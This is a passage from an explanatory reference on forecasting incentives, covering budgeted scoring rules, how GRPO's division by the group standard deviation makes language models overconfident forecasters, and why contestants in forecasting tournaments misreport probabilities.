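Suppose there are ten questions, each with two equally likely answers, and a student makes a single decision whether to study, which would give her a 10% chance of learning each answer. If the instructor divides a budget of 1 evenly, each question is worth at most 0.1, and studying raises her expected score by only 0.05. If he puts the whole budget on her surest question, she expects 0.5 without studying. If she studies, she has a 65% chance of learning at least one answer, and her expected score rises to about 0.83. This gain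 is more than six times the gain from dividing the budget evenly, and the advantage grows in proportion to the number of questions. Putting the whole budget on the surest question is the same as using the threshold rule with η = 1.

The truncated sum suits topics that take little effort relative to the chance of learning something, because the total then stays close to its average and the student rarely reaches the cap. The threshold rule suits topics that take a lot of effort relative to that chance. Hartline and colleagues prove that the better of the two always achieves at least 1/1091 of the value of the best possible rule with the same budget. This guarantee is very weak, but it covers the worst case, and the rules may do much better in practice.

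The guarantee also depends on students learning each answer either fully or not at all. Suppose studying a topic takes effort equivalent to 0.0025 of the budget and gives a 1% chance of learning the answer. A threshold rule can then motivate a student to study 51 topics. Now suppose instead that studying always moves her belief from 50% to either 50.5% or 49.5%. A single topic is equally easy to reward in both cases. But a bound derived by Hartline and colleagues implies that, in the second case, no proper rule with the same budget can motivate her to study more than four topics.

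## What does dividing by the group's standard deviation do in reinforcement learning?

GRPO divides a group's rewards by their standard deviation, so a developer who trains a language model with it transforms the model's scores, often without intending to. When the rewards are scores for probability estimates, the standard deviation depends on the outcome, so dividing by it changes which probability the training favors.

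### One group, step by step

Researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced GRPO in 2024. Suppose that a developer uses it to train a model to forecast, and that on the evidence in a certain prompt, the event has a probability of 0.7. Training then takes these steps:

1. The model answers the same prompt G times. Its sampling is random, so the reported probabilities differ.
2. A program scores all G answers against the same outcome.
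3. It subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward. This is mean-centering.
4. It divides the result by the group's standard deviation, plus a tiny constant ε that prevents division by zero. Steps 3 and 4 together are standardization, and the result is the answer's advantage.
5. The algorithm makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely, in proportion to the advantage.

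In this example, a group of four reports 0.6, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.8 under the quadratic score. The table shows the advantages with and without step 4. The averages weight the two outcomes by their true probabilities, 0.7 and 0.3.

| Report | Centered, if it happens | Centered, if not | Centered, average | Standardized, if it happens | Standardized, if not | Standardized, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
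| 0.6 | −0.065 | 0.135 | −0.005 | −1.52 | 1.36 | −0.66 |
| 0.7 (twice) | 0.005 | 0.005 | **0.005** | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 | 0.055 | −0.145 | −0.005 | 1.29 | −1.46 | **0.46** |

With mean-centering alone, the honest report has the highest average advantage, and training makes reports of 0.6 and 0.8 less likely. When the advantages are also divided by the group's standard deviation, 0.8 has the highest average advantage instead.

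### Why subtracting the mean is harmless

Subtracting the group's mean is as harmless as subtracting the rivals' average in a Peer score, because an answer doesn't influence the other answers' scores. This is true even though the mean depends on the outcome. In the example, it is 0.905 if the event happens and 0.505 if it doesn't.

The only complication is that each answer contributes 1/G of the mean it is compared with, so it loses 1/G of its own score. Bereket and Leskovec work this out for a yes-or-no event. On average,

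advantage of a report = (G − 1)/G × (its expected score − the model's average expected score).

The factor is ¾ in a group of four and 15/16 in a group of sixteen. It is the same for every report, so it makes the update slightly smaller without changing its direction. Ye and colleagues prove the same for any number of outcomes and any group of at least two.

A leave-one-out baseline removes even this factor. RLOO (REINFORCE Leave-One-Out) subtracts the mean reward of the other answers from each answer's reward, which multiplies every centered reward by G/(G − 1). PPO instead trains a second model to predict the reward and subtracts the prediction.

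All of this assumes that each answer's reward depends only on that answer and the outcome. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, study rewards that also depend on the other answers in the group, such as a bonus for differing from them. In a group of two, both answers get the same bonus, so subtracting the mean cancels it. In one experiment, they rewarded a model for reproducing the spread of human answers to survey questions. GRPO with two answers per question and no division by the standard deviation raised the squared error from 0.20 to 0.49, because the model settled on the majority answer. A correction that credits each answer with its effect on the others lowered the error to 0.08. Subtracting the mean is therefore safe for ordinary proper scores, but not for a reward that also compares the forecasts in a group with each other.

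### Why the standard deviation tilts the target

In the example, the standard deviation of the four scores is 0.043 if the event happens and 0.099 if it doesn't. The reports are equally far apart in both cases, but near 0.7 the quadratic score is much more sensitive to the report if the event doesn't happen. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore makes a point of score worth 2.3 times as much if the event happens as if it doesn't.

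This is the tilted belief again, with one over the standard deviation as the value of a point. Write q(k) for the true probability of outcome k, and σₖ for the standard deviation of the model's scores when k happens. Ye and colleagues prove that in a large group, the standardized update points toward the probabilities

q(k)/(σₖ + ε), rescaled so that they add up to 1.

The target equals the truth only if the standard deviation is the same for every outcome. Otherwise the target depends on how the model's current reports vary, so it changes as the model learns. The proof assumes fixed evidence and covers a single update, not a whole training run.

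Dividing by the group's standard deviation usually pulls reported probabilities toward the likelier outcome, because scores are more spread out when the less likely outcome occurs. Dividing a prize by all contestants' total score usually has the opposite effect.

### How the tilt runs away

The rest of the mathematics in this part, down to the figures for several estimates, is this reference's own calculation. Suppose that the reports on a yes-or-no event cluster near some value p̂, that the group is large and that ε is negligible. Under every smooth, strictly proper rule, the gain from a slightly higher report and the loss from it are in the ratio (1 − p̂) to p̂. The standard deviations are in the same ratio, because they measure how much the score changes across nearby reports. Putting this into the formula for the target t gives

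t/(1 − t) = p/(1 − p) × p̂/(1 − p̂).

The target odds are the true odds times the current odds. If the true probability is 0.7 and the model reports 0.7, the target odds are 2.33 × 2.33 = 5.44, which is a probability of 0.845. Once the model reports 0.845, the target rises to 0.927, and at 0.927 it rises to 0.967. The target is always higher than the current report, so the only stable report is 1.

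When a group's reports are close together, dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the gains and losses and leaves only their direction. A report one standard deviation above the group's average gets an advantage of about +1 if the event happens and −1 if it doesn't, whatever that average is. If the event has probability p, the report's average advantage is therefore about 2p − 1, which is 0.4 when p is 0.7. This push toward higher reports doesn't weaken as the reports rise. With mean-centering alone and the quadratic score, the push is proportional to p − p̂, where p̂ is the report, so it falls to zero at the honest report and reverses above it.

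In a group of two, the higher-scoring answer gets exactly +1 and the other gets −1, however small the difference between their scores, as in a winner-take-all contest.

The model's reported probability ends at 1 if the event's true probability is above one half, and at 0 if it is below. This happens slowly when the true probability is near one half, since at 0.51 the push is only 0.02. But the push is always toward the likelier outcome, so a model trained this way can still pick that outcome as often as one that reports truthful probabilities. Checking only its accuracy would therefore not reveal that its probabilities are wrong.

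A larger ε would help, because it makes the two divisors more alike. With a quadratic score, reports whose standard deviation is 0.05, and an ε of 0.1, a true probability of 0.7 would lead to a report of about 0.77 instead of certainty. But developers choose ε only to avoid dividing by zero. Ye and colleagues used 0.000001, which is tens of thousands of times smaller than the standard deviations in the example. In practice, the process is more likely to stop because the model reaches the highest probability it may report, or because all the answers in a group become identical, leaving nothing to compare.

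### When the tilt flattens or shifts a forecast

Ye and colleagues point out that standardization can also flatten a forecast or move probability between outcomes. This is consistent with the runaway, which assumes two outcomes and tightly clustered reports.

Even with two outcomes, the target can be less extreme than the truth for a while. If the true probability is 0.7 but the model reports about 0.4, the target is 0.61. This is too low but higher than the current report, so the model moves up. Once its report passes one half, the target exceeds 0.7. If the reports are spread evenly over the whole range, the two standard deviations are equal and the target equals the true probability. In simulations, Bereket and Leskovec found that the advantages were close to correct when the reports were spread evenly, and favored overconfidence once the reports had gathered around the true value. A model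 can therefore improve at first and get worse later.

With three or more outcomes, the target depends on which probabilities the answers disagree about. For example, if the true probabilities are 50%, 30% and 20%, the model's reports average the same, and the developer uses the log score, then reports that vary by the same amount for each outcome give a target of 66%, 24% and 11%, which is sharper than the truth. If the reports instead vary by 5 percentage points for the first two outcomes and by only 1 for the third, the target becomes 46%, 17% and 37%. The third outcome's share nearly doubles because the answers' scores hardly differ when it occurs, and dividing by the standard deviation inflates those small differences.

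Ye and colleagues prove that the target is at least as sharp as the truth if more likely outcomes have smaller standard deviations.

### Several estimates, one reward

If each answer contains several estimates and its reward is the sum of their scores, the divisor is the standard deviation of the group's total scores. That standard deviation depends on all the outcomes together.

Suppose two independent events each have a probability of 0.7, and the reports for both cluster near 0.7. In suitable units, each event's score has a standard deviation of 0.3 if the event happens and 0.7 if it doesn't. If the two reports vary independently, the standard deviation of the total is √(0.3² + 0.3²) = 0.42 if both events happen, 0.76 if one does and 0.99 if neither does. After division, a point is worth an average of 0.7/0.42 + 0.3/0.76 ≈ 2.04 if the first event happens and 0.7/0.76 + 0.3/0.99 ≈ 1.22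 if it doesn't. The target odds are 2.33 × 2.04/1.22 ≈ 3.90, or a probability of about 0.80. This is lower than the 0.845 for a single estimate because each event now determines only part of the divisor.

The next table shows the first target and the point at which the reports settle, if the model keeps moving toward its target.

| Estimates in one answer | First target | Where the reports settle |
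|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.845 | certainty |
| 2 | 0.796 | certainty |
| 3 | 0.769 | 0.869 |
| 5 | 0.743 | 0.763 |
| 10 | 0.721 | 0.724 |

Two estimates aren't enough to stop the runaway when both events have a probability of 0.7, but they can be enough when the events are less certain. If both have a probability of 0.6, the reports settle at about 0.73.

These figures assume a large group, a negligible ε, independent events with the same probability, and reports that vary slightly, equally and independently of each other. The last assumption matters most, because some answers may be bolder than others about every event. Suppose each answer gives the same probability for both events. With the reports near 0.7, a slightly bolder answer scores higher only if both events happen, which has a probability of 0.49. Standardization then pushes the reports down until they settle at one half. So a summed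 reward can lead to exaggeration or hedging, depending on how the model's estimates vary together.

### Training runs with the log score

Bereket and Leskovec tested four methods on a simple task with known answers. They created 10,000 yes-or-no questions in 20 categories and drew each category's probability of "yes" uniformly between 0 and 1. In place of a language model, they used a table of adjustable numbers to choose one of 99 probabilities, from 0.01 to 0.99, for each category. The reward was the log score.

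The second test used a real language model, Qwen3-4B, and real experiments with CRISPR, a technique for altering genes. The model had to give the probability, as a percentage from 1 to 99, that reducing a gene's activity would strongly affect a given trait of a cell. During training, it answered each question four times. The researchers measured calibration error by sorting the forecasts into ten bins and averaging the gap between the mean forecast and the actual frequency in each bin.

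| | GRPO | GRPO without the division | RLOO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up questions, calibration error | 0.239 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.005 |
| Made-up questions, accuracy | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| CRISPR, calibration error | 0.292 | 0.036 | 0.040 | 0.038 |
| CRISPR, accuracy | 67% | 68% | 68% | 67% |

On the made-up questions, the model trained with standard GRPO ended up reporting 0.99 for every category with a probability above one half and 0.01 for every category below. This is the runaway, and only the limits on what the model could report stopped it. The size of the calibration error is also consistent with the runaway. If the true probabilities are spread evenly, the more likely answer is right 75% of the time on average, so a model that always gives it 99% should have a calibration error of about 0.24.

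Accuracy hardly changed, as the direction of the push would suggest. But the exaggeration destroyed useful information, because a model that gives 0.99 to every event more likely than not can't rank a 55% event below a 95% event. The chance that a random "yes" case received a higher probability than a random "no" case (counting ties as half) fell from 0.82 to 0.75 on the made-up questions, and from 0.72 to 0.69 on the gene experiments.

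Ratio clipping made no noticeable difference on the made-up questions, even with ten updates per batch and the clipping limit tightened from the usual 0.2 to 0.001.

The 0.292 figure may not be the best result that training with the division can produce. For the other three methods, Bereket and Leskovec evaluated the version with the best reward on held-out data. With the division, that reward began to fall early, and they deliberately evaluated a later version to see where its predictions ended up. Stopping the training early would have done less harm.

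### The AlphaBet experiment

Ye and colleagues made a similar comparison in 2026 with a much larger model, GLM-4.5-Air, which searched for news before it forecast. They trained it with the Brier score and with the log score, once with the division and once without it for each score, and kept everything else the same. Each group had 16 answers. The table shows how the trained models scored after 39 training steps, when tested on 3,188 forecasts about events they hadn't trained on. Lower is better for the Brier figure, which is a penalty between 0 and 2, and higher is better for the log score.

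| Trained with | Division | Brier penalty | Log score | Invalid forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | yes | 0.763 | −2.005 | 121 |
| Brier score | no | **0.673** | **−1.515** | 3 |
| Log score | yes | 0.779 | −2.127 | 10 |
| Log score | no | **0.687** | **−1.542** | 13 |

Before training, the model's Brier penalty was 0.731. Training with division by the group's standard deviation therefore made its forecasts worse, while training without it improved them.

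This table gives invalid forecasts the worst possible score, which exaggerates the difference in the first pair. The researchers therefore also compared each pair on the forecasts that were valid in both runs, 3,064 in the Brier pair and 3,165 in the log pair. Removing the division still improved both scores significantly, but the differences in accuracy were not significant. The division mostly harmed calibration, and the model trained with it was too confident. Most of the questions had more than two possible answers, so the tilt could in principle have gone another way.

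Each combination was trained only once, so the statistical tests account for the choice of questions but not for luck in training. Luck is still an unlikely explanation, because the result appeared under both scores and in the direction that Bereket and Leskovec had found. A second limitation is that the model had usually found different articles for the 16 answers in a group, whereas the proof assumes that the answers share the same evidence.

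### Who else leaves out the division

Some developers had already dropped the division, for different reasons. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model on questions from the prediction market Polymarket, using the Brier score. They argued that an overconfident forecaster usually gains a little and occasionally loses a lot, and that dividing by the standard deviation hides how large the rare loss is. With the division, 39.3% of forecasts were in the lowest or highest tenth of the range, many at exactly 0 or 1. Without it, 7.9% of forecasts were in those two tenths.

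An extreme forecast can be right, so these shares don't measure calibration. But the model gave a probability of 1 to events despite doubts about them in its written reasoning.

Leaving out the division also caused some answers to switch between English and Chinese or break into gibberish. Turtel and colleagues added penalties for such text when they trained on a larger set of 100,000 questions, which reduced both problems. The final model trained without the division had a calibration error of 0.054, compared with 0.089 before training.

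*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) dropped the division to make training more stable. Its rewards sometimes vary little within a group, and dividing by a small standard deviation turns trivial differences into large updates. The paper cites *Beyond Binary Rewards* as a precedent. With the Brier penalty used in that earlier work, calibration error on one set of questions was 0.03, compared with 0.37 under a reward for correct answers alone. Because the reward changed, this comparison can't isolate the effect of the division.

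Turtel and colleagues write that the division stabilizes updates, while Chandak and colleagues say that removing it stabilizes them. Both can be right, because the division shrinks unusually large differences in reward and magnifies unusually small ones, so whether it stabilizes updates depends on which are more common.

The best-known version without the division is Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), which Liu, Chen and colleagues presented in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025). It wasn't designed for forecasting. When a model solves mathematics problems for a reward of 1 or 0, the standard deviation is 0.5 on a problem it gets right half the time and about 0.1 on one it gets right 1% of the time. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore scales up the weight of the harder problem five times as much. Liu and colleagues call this a difficulty bias, because very easy and very hard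 questions count for more than they should.

This bias differs from the one in forecasting. A mathematics problem has a fixed answer, so the division changes how strongly the model learns from that problem but not which answer is best. A forecasting question can resolve either way, and the division weights the two outcomes differently within the same question. The forecasting bias can still arise in mathematics if the reward also scores the model's stated confidence. The model will solve some problems and fail others that look alike to it, and the division can then weight its successes and failures differently.

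### The case for keeping it

Much of the evidence in favor of the division comes from problems with fixed answers. In *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026) see the division as an automatic adjustment of the step size. When a model's answers to a question are split between right and wrong, the expected reward can change sharply as the model changes, so smaller steps are safer. Larger steps are safe when most of the answers are right or most are wrong. The researchers prove that this adjustment speeds up learning under certain conditions, including that every question has one correct answer and the reward is 1 or 0.

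In Ge and colleagues' experiments with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the version with the division scored about 3 percentage points higher on easier school mathematics problems and 7 points higher on harder ones after 300 steps. With a 7-billion-parameter model that could already solve most of its training problems, the methods performed indistinguishably. Ge and colleagues explain that the division helps only when the questions still differ in difficulty.

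Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that, for right-or-wrong rewards, the standard deviation is exactly the size of the update. GRPO divides by it, Dr. GRPO does not, and DAPO discards the groups in which it is zero. A developer who removes the division therefore also changes which questions the model learns from most.

Removing the division made little difference in other tests on mathematics. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), a model with 4 billion parameters solved 23.4% of competition problems on its first attempt with the division and 23.5% without it. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), a smaller model trained for 80 steps reached 52.6% with standard GRPO. Two runs without the division and without GRPO's adjustment for answer length reached 52.9% and 54.4%.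 Their average gain over standard GRPO was smaller than the difference between the two runs.

The clearest evidence against simply removing the division comes from *GDPO* (2026), which trained small models to use software tools and added together one reward for a correct call and another for the correct format. With the division, a model with 1.5 billion parameters used the correct format 76% of the time. Without it, the model averaged 0% over five runs, down from 5% before training. Its accuracy in using the tools was similar, at 30.2% with the division and 29.3% without. A developer who removes the division when rewarding both forecasts and a required format should check that the model still learns the format. In the AlphaBet experiment, removing the division caused no such failure, and in the Brier pair it greatly reduced the number of invalid answers.

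*GDPO* standardizes each reward separately before adding them, which raised the share of correct formats to 81%. Doing this for several probability estimates in one answer would be worse than using a shared divisor, because each estimate's divisor would again depend only on its own outcome. By the calculation above, ten estimates of 0.7 would all move to certainty, whereas under a shared divisor they would settle at 0.724.

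## Do the distortions fade when there are many estimates?

Many forecasters and organizers believe that the distortions disappear when there are enough questions. One question among hundreds hardly changes the total, so there seems little point in lying about it. Aldous (2021), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, says that honesty is best "in the long run" under squared-error scoring. Metaculus tells its forecasters that its squared prize formula is "essentially proper" if a tournament has enough independent questions.

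Aldous's remark is correct about a forecaster's own expected score, but Aldous ends the same article by noting that someone who only wants to win shouldn't report truthfully. With hundreds of questions, whether the wish to win still distorts reports depends mainly on how far ahead or behind a forecaster expects to be.

### The pull on a single report

Suppose a forecaster competes against one rival on n independent questions and is choosing her report on one of them. Her lead from the other questions is a sum of many independent amounts, so it roughly follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation s, where μ is negative if she expects to trail. As before, a point is worth the chance that it turns a loss into a win. That chance rises with her score on this question if she expects to trail and falls if she expects to lead.

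Putting these values into the tilted belief gives a simple approximation. If she believes p, her rival reports q and the score is quadratic, her best report r satisfies

log-odds of r ≈ log-odds of p − 2(r − q) · μ/s².

A forecaster who trails should therefore move her report away from her rival's, and one who leads should move hers toward it. A pass mark has the same effect as a rival whose report q is one half, because a report of one half earns the same score whatever happens.

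If her lead is z standard deviations, then μ/s² equals z/s. Because s grows in proportion to √n, the pull on each report is proportional to z/√n, which fades as n grows if z stays small. But if one forecaster gains a steady amount per question, μ and s² both grow in proportion to n, and the pull stays the same however many questions there are.

The table applies the formula to a forecaster who believes 0.7 while her rival reports 0.6. Their forecasts typically differ by 0.2. *Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) shows that the standard deviation of the gap between their totals is then at most 0.2√n, and the table uses that maximum.

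| Questions | One deviation ahead | One deviation behind | 2.5 deviations behind | Behind by 0.01 points per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.682 | 0.726 | 0.789 | 0.712 |
| 400 | 0.690 | 0.712 | 0.734 | 0.712 |
| 1,600 | 0.695 | 0.706 | 0.715 | 0.712 |

The fourth column is a rough guide to larger contests. If 100 forecasters are equally good and their totals are independent, the best of them finishes about 2.5 standard deviations above the average. Each of them therefore has to aim at a mark well above the total she expects, and she needs many more questions before honesty is nearly optimal. (Putting ten estimates in one answer can dilute GRPO's distortion in a similar way.)

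MacKay describes following this logic without working it out, in a tournament that the mathematics department at the University of York ran on the 2010 football World Cup. With a few games to go, MacKay was in front and, to protect the lead, submitted more cautious probabilities than the calculated ones, noticing that they almost matched the bookmakers'. The runner-up, the head of department, turned out to have been taking probabilities from the bookmakers' odds all along, so MacKay's reports had become almost the same as the runner-up's.

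### When the best forecaster hedges

The bell curve is a poor description of leads of many standard deviations, so the formula is unreliable when one forecaster is far better than the rest. Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024) prove what happens in such a case without using the formula, in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions*. They call the belief in long-run honesty "folklore" and cite Aldous's remark as an example.

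In their model, each event has a probability of either p or 1 − p, chosen at random. One forecaster learns the true probability of every event. Her rivals do not, so they believe each event has a probability of one half. The forecaster with the highest total quadratic score wins.

Take probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and describe each event so that its likely outcome is "yes". The informed forecaster then believes 0.9 every time. If she reports r throughout and her rivals report 0.5, a little algebra shows that she wins when the share of events that happen is above the midpoint between r and 0.5. With 32 events, this gives:

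| Her report | Share of events that must happen | Chance of losing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (honest) | more than 70% | about 1 in 1,200 |
| 0.7 (halfway) | more than 60% | about 1 in 180,000 |

She expects to win easily and can lose only if an unusual number of unlikely outcomes occur. Hedging lowers her expected score, but she loses fewer points if they do occur.

Monroe and colleagues prove the general result with the same geometry that explained pass marks. The possible outcomes are the corners of a cube with one dimension per event, and the forecaster whose report is nearest to the corner that occurs wins. If at least 70% of the events happen, the halfway report is nearer to the outcome than any rival's report, and if fewer happen, it is nearer than the honest report. The halfway report therefore wins whenever the honest report would, and sometimes when the honest report would lose.

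Against rivals who report exactly one half, she could do even better by reporting 0.51. The halfway report leaves some room on both sides, so the argument also works when everyone is only roughly honest. Monroe and colleagues call a set of reports near-truthful if its root-mean-square distance from the forecaster's beliefs is small. In their example with probabilities of 0.9 and at least 32 events, moving every report by 0.2 is strictly better than any set of reports within 0.04 of those beliefs. The contest therefore has no equilibrium in which everyone is that close to honest, however many events the organizer adds.

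The model is solved completely only for very small contests. With one event, both sides exaggerate. The informed forecaster reports certainty in the more likely outcome, and a single uninformed rival picks 0 or 1 at random. With two events of probability 0.4, the informed forecaster reports one half for both events 37.5% of the time, and otherwise reports 0 for one and one half for the other. The equilibrium with many events is still unknown. The uninformed rivals would probably gamble instead of staying at one half, which would change what the informed forecaster should do.

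The theorem shows that the folklore is wrong about reports, but the leader gains very little by hedging. Over 32 events, moving from 0.9 to 0.7 lowers her expected score by 1.28 points and raises her chance of winning by about 0.0008. She would prefer this hedge to honesty only if the prize were worth more to her than about 1,600 points of score. The gain shrinks further with more events, as it does for any steady gap in skill, because the outcome of the contest becomes more certain as the number of questions grows. A forecaster who cares even slightly about her score, or finds strategizing tiresome, may well stay honest.

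An organizer who only wants to identify the best forecaster may not mind the hedging either. Monroe and colleagues conjecture that with enough events the best forecaster still wins with high probability in some equilibrium, even though her reports are far from her beliefs.

### Evenly matched contestants

The same paper proves that two contestants will be approximately truthful if each is unsure enough about the outcomes and the other's reports, and neither expects to win or lose by much. Roughly, each must think her chance of winning is between 0.2 and 0.8, whatever she reports.

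The proof treats a forecaster's chance of winning as a function of her score on one question. When the rest of the contest is uncertain enough, this function is nearly a straight line over the range that one question can cover. Let β be the slope of the line and ε the largest gap between the line and the true chance. Misreporting by d costs her βd² along the line, and the gaps can give back at most 2ε. She therefore never misreports by more than

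d = √(2ε/β).

This limit shrinks at least as fast as one over the fourth root of the number of events, as long as the conditions still hold. It applies to every report, not just to the average.

The theorem gives the direction of the effect but not a useful estimate of its size. With the constants in the proof, the limit on the error in a reported probability drops below 1 only if there are more than 20 million events, and a limit of 1 rules out nothing because the error can't be larger than that anyway. The bell-curve calculation suggests that reports get close to the truth far sooner, at a few hundred questions for two forecasters within one standard deviation of each other.

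The conditions also conflict. Adding events makes each one matter less, but it also separates forecasters of different skill until the weaker one has no chance of winning. Monroe and colleagues therefore expect the result to apply to contests of moderate length in which the best forecaster has a peer. They also expect honesty to weaken quickly as more good forecasters enter, because each then has to beat the best of the others. They conjecture that in real contests even the leading group exaggerates unless it has only two members.

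In *Equilibria in Large Position-Optimization Games*, Frongillo, Hsu and colleagues (2026) study contests in which all forecasters hold the same beliefs and know that they do. If there are enough forecasters, every report in equilibrium is 0 or 1. For example, when a single event has a probability of 0.7 and 200 forecasters all follow the same strategy, each reports 1 with a probability within 0.005 of 0.7, and otherwise reports 0. The share who report 1 is then close to the true probability, but no individual report is informative, including the winner's.

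This result requires more forecasters than there are combinations of outcomes, so it applies only to contests with a handful of questions. Ten events have 1,024 combinations, and the 63 games in Kaggle's basketball contest have about nine quintillion. Frongillo and colleagues don't settle what happens with fewer forecasters, but they suspect that reports away from 0 and 1 may then win more often.

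### The squared prize formula

Metaculus divides its prize pool in proportion to the square of each forecaster's total, counting only positive totals, so forecasters don't need to beat any particular rival. Suppose a forecaster's share of the pool is small and she expects a total of μ Peer points, well above zero. Let Δ be the difference between the Peer scores that her report would earn if the event happened and if it didn't. The slope of the square is proportional to the total, so her best report differs from her belief by about Δ/μ in log-odds. If she has a steady edge over the field, μ grows in proportion to the number of estimates, n, and the distortion shrinks like 1/n.

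A forecaster who expects only to match the field has a total centered on zero. The formula leaves out the negative half of the possible totals, and the distortion is about 1.25Δ/s. Since s grows like √n, the distortion shrinks only like 1/√n. If a forecaster expects to lose ground on every question, perhaps because she thinks the others know more, the distortion approaches a fixed size.

The next table gives the best report on one question for a belief of 0.7 when all rivals report 0.6. The edge of 20 points per question is Sylvain's figure for a good forecaster. The calculation assumes that the Peer score on each of the other questions has a standard deviation of 60 points.

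| Other questions | Expects +20 per question | Expects 0 | Expects −20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.718 | 0.755 | over 0.95 |
| 120 | 0.704 | 0.722 | 0.83 |
| 480 | 0.701 | 0.710 | 0.81 |

Metaculus is therefore right about good forecasters in long tournaments. Its statement is less accurate for an average entrant in a tournament of about 30 questions, although reporting 0.755 instead of 0.7 on this one question raises her expected prize by only about 0.2%. The forecaster in the last column has a large distortion that never disappears, but with 480 questions she has practically no chance of a prize whatever she reports.

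Dividing by everyone's squared totals doesn't change how fast the distortion fades for a forecaster with a steady edge. If her share of the pool is h and her rivals' totals are fixed, the division multiplies the distortion by 1 − 4h, so the distortion reverses when her share exceeds a quarter. For someone close to the $50 minimum, the distortion fades like z/√n, as it does under a pass mark.

Under the exponential rule that Metaculus abandoned in 2024, the distortions don't fade with more independent questions, because the best report on each question doesn't depend on the others. For a forecaster with a small share of the pool, a tournament with 1,000 independent questions therefore distorts each report as much as a tournament with one.

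### Questions that move together

These rates all assume that the questions are independent. Suppose instead that the questions come in groups of ten that always resolve the same way. One outcome then moves the total by ten times as many points, but the standard deviation of the total rises only by a factor of √10. In a close race, the pull away from truthful estimates is therefore √10 times as strong, the same as in a contest with a tenth as many independent questions.

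Adding questions doesn't help at all if they all depend on the same event. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that benchmarks can reward gambling, and gives the example of a model that forecasts American politics in 2025 from the standpoint of 2023, when it gives each side a 50% chance of winning the presidential election. Suppose the answers to 100 questions all depend on who wins. If every other contestant honestly reports 50% on each question, a contestant who picks a winner and answers all 100 accordingly has an even chance of first place, and her chance would be the same with 10,000 questions.

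Organizers can reduce this problem by giving related questions less weight. Metaculus typically lowers the weight of a question that is highly correlated with others in the same tournament. If ten questions always resolve the same way, giving each a weight of one tenth makes the group count as one question. This stops one event from dominating the total, though it doesn't create more independent questions.

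Frongillo et al. (2025), in *Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events*, prove the first guarantees of accuracy and approximate truthfulness that don't assume events are independent, though for a different way of choosing the winner. They let each event be strongly correlated with up to b others. Their guarantee of accuracy requires a number of events that grows with b², so groups ten times as large could require a hundred times as many events, but the true requirement may be lower.

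### Simulated tournaments

Sempere and Lawsen (2021) measured the incentive with simulations in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*. In their main example, forecasters answer five questions, giving a full probability distribution for a number each time. One forecaster knows the true distributions and competes against 30 others who make errors. Scoring follows the rule Metaculus used at the time, and only a top-three finish counts.

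| What the perfect forecaster does | Chance of a top-three place |
|---|---|
| Reports the truth | 13.46% |
| Distorts one of the five answers | 16.2% |
| Distorts two of them | 17.3% |

The best single distortion moved the center of one forecast by 50 units, although the quantities being forecast had a standard deviation of only about 20. In effect, the forecaster accepted that they would probably score badly on that question, hoping for a surprise that nobody else had predicted.

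Sempere and Lawsen ran 5,000 simulated tournaments for each distortion they tried. The difference between 13.46% and 16.2% is nearly four standard errors, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. But they picked the best of many distortions, so the true gain is probably somewhat smaller.

With more than about ten questions, forecasters gained much less from distorting a single answer. This is consistent with each answer mattering less in a longer contest, but it doesn't show that honesty becomes the best strategy overall, because a forecaster can distort more answers when there are more questions.

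Their other simulations suggest that the problem can persist with more questions. In a contest with ten yes-or-no questions and 35 entrants, some skilled forecasters took their estimate closest to 50% and changed it at random to 0% or 100%. They reached the top five more often than equally skilled forecasters who reported honestly. Even forecasters with large errors did better than the honest group.

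In another run, with 30 questions and 100 entrants, the forecaster who knew the true distributions finished in the top five only about 10% of the time. Entrants whose forecasts were centered slightly off the truth did so about 15% of the time. Some of them were deliberately overconfident on five questions, but others were just less skilled.

### When the best forecaster loses anyway

A less skilled forecaster can therefore have a better chance of winning than a more skilled one, even without any strategy. This is the paradox in the title of Aldous's article. He simulated 300 contestants who honestly reported their estimates for 100 yes-or-no questions, with true probabilities spread from 0.05 to 0.95. The contestants' typical errors ranged evenly from zero for the best to 0.3 for the worst.

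The winner was most likely to be around the 100th most accurate of the 300 contestants, and the most accurate contestant never won. Accuracy still helped in any comparison between two people. Someone who knew the true probabilities beat someone with a typical error of 0.1 in 87% of contests.

The most accurate contestants give nearly the same answers, so they earn nearly the same total. Contestants with moderate errors have lower expected totals, but their answers differ more, and there are many of them, so a few will by luck have most of their errors point toward what actually happens.

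The result depends on the range of skill. When even the best contestants had errors of 0.1 or 0.15, the more accurate ones won more often, though less often than one might expect. Aldous also points out that the model assumes errors are independent across questions and contestants. Real forecasters read the same news and tend to err in the same direction, so they submit fewer different combinations of answers than the simulated contestants do.

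With enough questions, the more skilled forecaster is likely to win, but a large field makes the number needed much higher. Suppose every event has a true probability of one half, and a contestant's estimates are all off by 0.1, up or down at random. MacKay calculates that she beats a forecaster who knows the true probabilities about 16% of the time over 100 questions and about 2% of the time over 400. If 300 contestants all make errors of this size independently, at least one of them is almost certain to beat that forecaster over 400 questions. The chance falls to about one third over 900 questions and about 1% over 1,600.

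## Which contest rules keep forecasts honest?

Adding questions to a winner-take-all contest doesn't reliably keep forecasts honest, so several groups of researchers have instead changed the rule for picking the winner. Most of their rules use a lottery, because no deterministic contest can be strictly incentive compatible.

### Turning scores into winning chances

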